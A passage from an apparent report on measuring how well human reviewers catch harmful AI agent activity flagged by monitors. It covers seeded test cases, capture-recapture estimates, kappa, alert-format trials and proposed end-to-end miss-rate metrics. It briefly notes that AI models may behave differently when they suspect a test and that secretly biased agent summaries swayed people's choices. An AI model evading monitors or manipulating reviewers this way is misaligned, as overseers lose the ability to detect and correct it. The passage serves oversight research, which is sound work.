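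The company can check whether reviewers recognise seeded cases as fake by including harmless ones made in the same way. If reviewers escalate 30% of these but only 10% of similar real flags that turn out harmless, they are probably reacting to signs of fabrication. The company can also ask reviewers to guess which cases were seeded and see whether they do better than chance. Real incidents from another team, with the names changed, should be harder to recognise than invented ones.

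Seeded cases may change how reviewers behave even if reviewers can't recognise any of them. A sample of 50 ordinary flags from the running example includes about four harmful ones. Adding five harmful seeded cases raises the harmful share from about 7% to 16%, which probably makes reviewers more alert. A company that tests its reviewers for one month and then stops should expect them to miss more afterwards, so it is better to seed a few cases all the time.

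### Reading dismissed flags again

Seeded cases can only test for harm that somebody thought of. To find other misses, the company can have a second person read a random sample of dismissed flags. That person shouldn't know the first reviewer's decision, so the sample should also include some flags that the first reviewer escalated.

If reviewer A reads all 1,080 flags in the example, A will dismiss 924, of which 24 are harmful. A random sample of 200 dismissals would contain about five harmful cases. A second reader with the same abilities would catch three or four of them but would also escalate about 20 harmless ones. Someone has to investigate these 23 or so cases, or the company will greatly overestimate how much its reviewers miss. The company also has to allow for the harmful cases the second reader missed.

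If two people independently read the same flags, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. Suppose A finds 56 confirmed harmful cases, B finds 72, and 50 of these are the same. B found 50 of A's 56 cases, or 89%, so B's 72 cases are probably about 89% of the total:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{56 \times 72}{50} \approx 81$$

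Reviewers A and B together found 78 harmful cases, so about three are still missing. This estimate assumes that a case A finds is no easier for B than any other, which is optimistic because some transcripts are hard for everyone. If both had found 54 of the same cases, they would have found 74 in total, and the estimated number of harmful cases would be 75. That would imply one missing case, when six of the 80 harmful cases would actually be missing.

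Agreement between reviewers is a useful check on whether they share a definition of harm, but a raw percentage exaggerates it when nearly all flags are harmless. Two reviewers who each escalated a random 5% of flags would agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

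Suppose two reviewers each escalate five of the same 100 flags, and three of those flags are escalated by both. They agree on 96% of the flags, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.58. Low agreement suggests that the criteria for escalation are unclear. Reviewers who agree may still be wrong, since two people can easily overlook the same backdoor.

Having two people read everything would double the cost, and Becker and colleagues note that experiments have had mixed results on whether it reduces misses of rare targets. Still, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases improved detection no more than double screening did. For flags where a miss would be very serious, a second reader may be worth the money even if the company also inserts known cases.

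### Comparing two alert formats

A company can use the same methods to test whether a new alert format works better than the old one. Suppose the old format shows only a score and a p-value, and the new one shows the past frequency, severity and time left. The company could recruit ten reviewers and prepare 40 harmful seeded cases, along with many harmless ones. For each case, a random half of the reviewers would see the old format and the other half the new one. That gives 200 readings of harmful cases in each format, roughly enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 90%.

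The weakness of this design is that reviewers remember what they learn. Someone who has read in the new format that 5% of credential flags are harmful still knows it when using the old format, so the formats will seem more alike than they are. Assigning each reviewer to a single format avoids this but requires many more people, because readings by the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between one person's readings is 0.05, the required number of readings almost triples, and the trial needs about 30 reviewers instead of ten.

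The share of harmful cases in the trial also matters. Keeping it at 7.4% would mean each reviewer reads 540 flags, which would take 270 hours at half an hour per flag. If a quarter of the flags were harmful, each reviewer would need only 80 hours, but would probably be more alert than usual, as the breast cancer specialists described earlier seem to have been in the laboratory. A company could use the shorter trial to choose a format, then check the result with a few seeded cases in the live queue.

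It should decide in advance what to measure and which outcome matters most.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Misses | Share of harmful cases not escalated, with unopened and dismissed cases counted separately |
| Unnecessary escalations | Share of harmless cases escalated |
| Time | Minutes spent on each flag, and hours from the flag to any action |
| Ability and willingness | d′ and c for each format |

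The most important measure is usually how many harmful cases reviewers miss, weighted by severity. Misses on unopened cases should be counted separately, because an alert can either lead reviewers to skip a harmful flag or mislead them while they read it. The trial must therefore let reviewers leave flags unopened, as they can in ordinary work.

The last row helps the company avoid mistaking more escalation for better judgment. If the new format increases both catches and unnecessary escalations while d′ stays the same, it has only made reviewers more willing to escalate, which the company could have achieved by telling them to escalate more often.

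### What AI companies have tested

AI companies have started to test their monitors this way. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has inserted failures of varying severity into real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's auto mode and a similar OpenAI system would miss. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that nobody had run or published a comparable test of the people who read the flags. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

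Similarly, *Airport Passenger Screening*, a 2003 GAO document, reported that TSA collected little information on how well its screeners detected threats and had not yet begun to use fake images.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report two measures. The first is an end-to-end miss rate, the share of flaws planted across all agent activity that neither the monitors nor the reviewers catch. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of traffic, the monitor flags 80% of the planted flaws it sees, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers catch 70% of what reaches them. The system catches about 40% of the flaws, so its miss rate is about 60%. Raising the reviewers' catch rate to 90% would reduce the miss rate to about 48%. The company should record the stage at which each planted flaw was missed, because the overall miss rate doesn't show which stage needs work.

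This measure probably makes a system look better than it is, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. It would still be far more informative than the monitor's detection rate alone.

Planted flaws could also test how far AI-written summaries sway reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The trial was about research decisions, but a company could run a similar test on reviewers by planting a harmful transcript with a reassuring summary and seeing whether they look further.

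The other proposed measure is the time from an agent's action to an adequate response, which includes the time until the monitor raises a flag, the time until a person reads it, and the time until someone fixes the problem. Anthropic has reported that reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript's creation, but it has not reported how quickly staff resolve the problems they find. Flags that nobody reads should count as still waiting. Otherwise, a company that reads 50 flags within two days and ignores the other 99,950 could report a review time of two days.

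Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report separately the flags that AI agents resolve without a person. Otherwise a company could shorten its review times by taking people out of the process.
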